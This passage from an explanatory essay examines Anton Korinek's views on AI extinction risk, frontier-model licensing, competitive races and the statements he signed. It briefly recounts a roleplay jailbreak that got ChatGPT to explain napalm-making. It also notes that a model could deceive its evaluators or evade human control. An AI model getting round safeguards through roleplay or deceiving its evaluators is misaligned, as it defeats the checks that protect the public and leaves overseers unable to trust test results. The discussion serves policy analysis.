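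It is also hard to put a dollar value on extinction. The $10 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, and it makes less sense for large ones. At a 10 percent risk, it implies each person would pay $1 million, more than most people have. It also leaves out everyone not yet born. Growiec and Prettner point out that if future welfare counts as much as present welfare, a future in which humanity never dies out is infinitely valuable, and no finite benefit could compensate for losing it.

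This problem is manageable for spending decisions. Leaving out future generations understates the loss from extinction, so Jones's figures are conservative in that respect, and they already justify far more spending. The size of the loss matters a great deal for launch decisions, since raising L from 2,000 to 4,000 in the example cuts the acceptable risk from 4.8 to 2.4 percent.

The hardest objection is that AI could also help people live longer. Growiec and Prettner count only consumption as a benefit, but Korinek explicitly included longevity, which changes the answer greatly. Jones's slides show that even very risk-averse people, with γ at 3, should accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI would halve death rates. Extra years of life aren't subject to the limit on the value of extra wealth. A selfish person also has no reason to prefer dying of cancer to dying because of AI, so only the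 total risk of death matters to them.

One reply is that society can delay AI, whereas the 25 percent figure applies to a choice between AI now and AI never. Around 60 million people die each year, a little under 1 percent of everyone alive. If AI would halve that, a year's delay would lead to additional deaths of fewer than 0.4 percent of people. A year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points would therefore save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. This holds only if developers use the time to make AI safer.

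Another reply is that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because when one person dies, children and communities carry on. Growiec and Prettner argue that people can hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction, so humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death. Jones's 25 percent is what selfish individuals would accept, and parents who care about their children's future would accept less.

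Even selfish people would disagree about how much risk to accept. An 80-year-old with cancer might reasonably take a gamble that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. No single level of risk suits them both, which makes it harder to defend leaving the decision to a few executives.

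## His regulatory proposals and the statements he has backed

In December 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, Korinek proposed a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. His essay, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, was written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He took his evidence from the "Facebook Files", a Wall Street Journal series that drew on revelations by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. He divided Facebook's problems into failures of direct control and failures of social control, an early version of the distinction between direct and social alignment.

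Facebook's AI model chose the posts in each user's feed by predicting which ones that user would engage with. Most of the harm was a failure of social control, because the model did what the company wanted. According to Haugen, Facebook knew from its own research that Instagram use was associated with serious mental health problems among teenage girls, and did too little about it. But the company also failed at direct control. Mark Zuckerberg set out to promote Covid-19 vaccines in March 2021, but the platform became a source of rampant misinformation. The model had about 12 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Korinek argued that with enough effort people could explain a single decision by such a model, but could not foresee all its decisions.

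He saw two weaknesses in existing regulation. No agency was responsible for some effects, such as those of social networks on users' mental health, and regulators mostly acted after the harm had happened. Later correction can't undo some harms, such as deaths in a riot that a social network helped to provoke.

Korinek called his proposed agency the AI Control Council and compared it to the bodies that the United States set up for aviation and nuclear power. It would fund research on direct control, a public good that he thought companies neglected. It would also decide which systems needed oversight, based on their size, computing power or reach. It could then demand impact assessments, audit the companies and order them to fix any problems it found. A social network might have to report on its users' mental health, and the developer of a tool like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures,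 on whether someone could use it to create new pathogens. Existing agencies would keep their responsibilities. For example, the highway safety regulator would still investigate self-driving car crashes, with the council as an adviser.

A council with these powers could have demanded the research that Haugen had to leak. It would have been less useful against a system that did catastrophic damage soon after release, because Korinek did not propose requiring companies to get permission before releasing a system.

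### Licensing frontier models

The main addition in July 2023 was a discussion of licenses for the most capable models, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Korinek was one of its 24 authors and one of its two contacts, and he helped set its direction. Being listed as an author did not commit anyone to every claim in the paper. A better guide to his own view is a shorter article with a similar title on the website Lawfare, which he wrote with only Markus Anderljung, a policy researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024).

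Both texts are about general-purpose models whose capabilities could threaten public safety on a large scale. Such a model might evade human control through deception, carry out devastating cyberattacks or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The proposals therefore address loss of control as well as misuse.

Frontier models are hard to regulate partly because nobody can reliably predict what they will be able to do. GPT-3 had been widely available for nine months before people discovered that it performed better when asked to think step by step, so tests before release can miss abilities that users find later.

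Safeguards also fail. In April 2023 a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. And models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. Within a week people had posted them on several websites. These problems make one another worse. A company can release a dangerous model without knowing it, and by the time anyone finds out, criminals may have copies that no regulator can recall.

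Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to work with industry, researchers and civil society on safety standards. Developers would have to tell regulators what they were building, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. An authority would enforce the standards through fines or, for the riskiest activities, through licenses like those for airlines and drug makers. The authority might have to license a model's development as well as its release, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies may use it internally. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023.

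They proposed that developers test each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would also examine the model, and the results would determine how the company could release it. A chatbot that answers elementary school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that helps create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be available only to customers whose identity the company had checked. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, the company should not release it and should consider deleting it. After a release, the developer might run a lighter version of the assessment every three months.

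Controllability tests are the part of the proposal most relevant to misalignment, and also the least mature. A license is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and Anderljung and Korinek acknowledge that a model that can deceive people might deceive its evaluators. They partly address this by placing the burden of proof on the company. For the riskiest systems, the company would have to present a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. If nobody could tell whether a model was safe, it would not be released. They wanted a new federal body, perhaps within the Department of Commerce, to judge these cases because the government had no power designed to stop a dangerous release.

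### Why competitors cut corners

Anderljung and Korinek doubted that companies could regulate themselves, especially as competition grew. Korinek had already written in 2021 that good regulation could prevent a race to the bottom.

Another hypothetical example, again not Korinek's, shows how such a race works. Two companies can each test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. Success is worth 10 in total, and each company loses 20 in a disaster. They split the 10 equally if they make the same choice, but if only one rushes, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. The last two columns give each company's average result after allowing for the risk of disaster.

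| Choices | Chance of disaster | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 1% | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| A rushes, B tests | 10% | 6.1 | −1.1 |
| Both rush | 20% | 0 | 0 |

A is better off rushing whatever B does, because it gets 6.1 instead of 4.75 if B tests, and 0 instead of −1.1 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 0. A company without a rival would test, because it would keep the whole 10 either way and rushing would only add risk. If society stands to gain 100 from success and lose 2,000 in a disaster, as in the earlier launch example, competition turns an expected gain of 79 into an expected loss of 320.

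A fine of 1.5 for rushing would make testing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. Both would then test, so neither would pay the fine, and each would earn 4.75 instead of nothing. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow if it were the only one doing so. The fine works only if the regulator can see who rushed, which is why disclosure matters so much in Korinek's proposals.

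The rule must also cover every serious competitor. If B is in another country and escapes the fine, it will rush, and A will lose 1.1 by complying. The chance of disaster still falls from 20 to 10 percent, so a national rule can be worth having even though it hurts the company that obeys it.

In his Harvard Business School interview, held no later than June 2025, Korinek said that neither the United States nor China wants AI to create massive risks for humanity, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He thought that once AI systems are capable of creating such risks, the leading countries should agree on common safety standards and a global framework, as they have for earlier dangerous technologies.

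He saw domestic rules as less urgent. He said one could argue that the United States did not need much AI regulation yet, partly because companies were regulating themselves. He wanted the government to hire people who understood the best systems, so that it could regulate well when it needed to. He also expected the rules to leave room for a lot of progress, because the risks arise in specific areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

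That is milder than the position he took with Anderljung in January 2024, when they thought the next generation of models was likely enough to be dangerous that regulating it was justified. Perhaps those models turned out safer than he had feared. But waiting for dangerous models fits poorly with the 2023 paper's warning that dangerous abilities can appear unnoticed and spread quickly. Rules that only cover weapons would also do little about a system that evades human control.

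In his December 2025 lecture, Korinek raised the possibility of slowing AI progress, but he was discussing economic disruption, so the remark is not evidence that he favors a pause to prevent loss of control.

### The statements

Korinek's clearest public commitment on extinction is his signature on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. He is listed as an economics professor at the University of Virginia and a fellow at Brookings. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. By signing, Korinek committed himself to treating extinction as a serious risk, but not to any estimate of its probability or any particular policy.

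Two other well-known appeals go further than his proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Much of the rest of the appeal resembles Korinek's proposals, including dedicated regulators, outside audits and public money for safety research.

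In October 2025 the same organization released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The licensing system in *Frontier AI Regulation* would instead have regulators judge models one at a time.

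These differences between the texts do not show whether Korinek signed either appeal, since someone can sign a letter without fully agreeing with it or agree without signing. Early copies of the pause letter's signatory list would also be poor evidence, because people had maliciously added false names, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023).

On July 13, 2026, Korinek released "We Must Act Now", his most prominent recent statement, which he helped to organize. He released it with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The statement is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*. The signatories say AI could become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They think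 this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They call for research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements people and benefits society.

More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* lists among them senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where Korinek now works.

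The only danger the statement names is economic. The word "guardrails" could also cover extinction and loss of control, but the statement mentions neither. Its signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, and Yann LeCun, who considers an AI catastrophe extremely unlikely. People who disagree that much about catastrophe could all sign because the text does not raise it. Korinek's support for the statement is good evidence that he considers economic preparation urgent, but it reveals nothing new about his view of misalignment.

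His own comment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), was also about adaptation. He said that societies had decades to adjust to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adjust to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". A more widely repeated line, "We are driving in the fog", is probably not his. Lichtenberg (2026) credits it to Korinek in the Fortune article *We are driving in the fog*, but the Stanford release credits it to Cunningham. The release is the better source because it came from the organizers' side and quotes Korinek and Cunningham separately.

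### The case against licensing

Licensing could protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than a new competitor can, and regulators who depend on the industry for expertise may come to share its views. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* goes further, arguing that if only a few organizations have full access to the most powerful models while everyone else gets a restricted version, those organizations could become more powerful than any state. Korinek has to take this risk seriously because he also worries about an unprecedented concentration of power.

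Anderljung and colleagues themselves acknowledge the danger and the possibility that governments would abuse their control over AI. Their remedies include waiting periods before officials can work for companies they regulated. Anderljung and Korinek add that the rules would apply only to the handful of companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. They want subsidies for smaller developers and antitrust action against companies that abuse their position.

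This is a good answer to the worry about start-ups, few of which could train a frontier model anyway. It is less convincing on political power, because antitrust law can break up a company's market position without giving the public access to its best model. But giving everyone access is no solution if the model can help someone create a pandemic. The better choice depends on whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders, which *Frontier AI Regulation* lists as an uncertainty.

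Others would put more effort into making society harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. For example, if companies that make DNA to order screen out dangerous sequences, they offer some protection against every AI model, including stolen and foreign ones. Anderljung and colleagues also support such screening, but as a complement to regulation. That seems right, because resilience works even when a license fails, but defenders need time to prepare and can prepare better if developers have to report new capabilities before release.

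Private standards are another option, and industry bodies can often revise them faster than legislators can change a law. They work if customers or insurers insist on them. Otherwise they face the problem in the two-company example, where each company gains by breaking a promise that both want kept. Anderljung and colleagues therefore treat voluntary certification as a useful first step.

American policy had not gone much beyond that step by December 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest models. Anderljung and Korinek welcomed it as a start, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union has gone further by imposing legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

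The closest American counterpart to Korinek's proposals is a voluntary commitment to outside audits, with no licensing requirement. On December 3, 2026, according to Reuters, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Anderljung and colleagues wanted auditors to have realistic access to the models and enough time to test them, and to publish their findings or send them to a regulator. They warned that shallow audits could create a false sense of safety.
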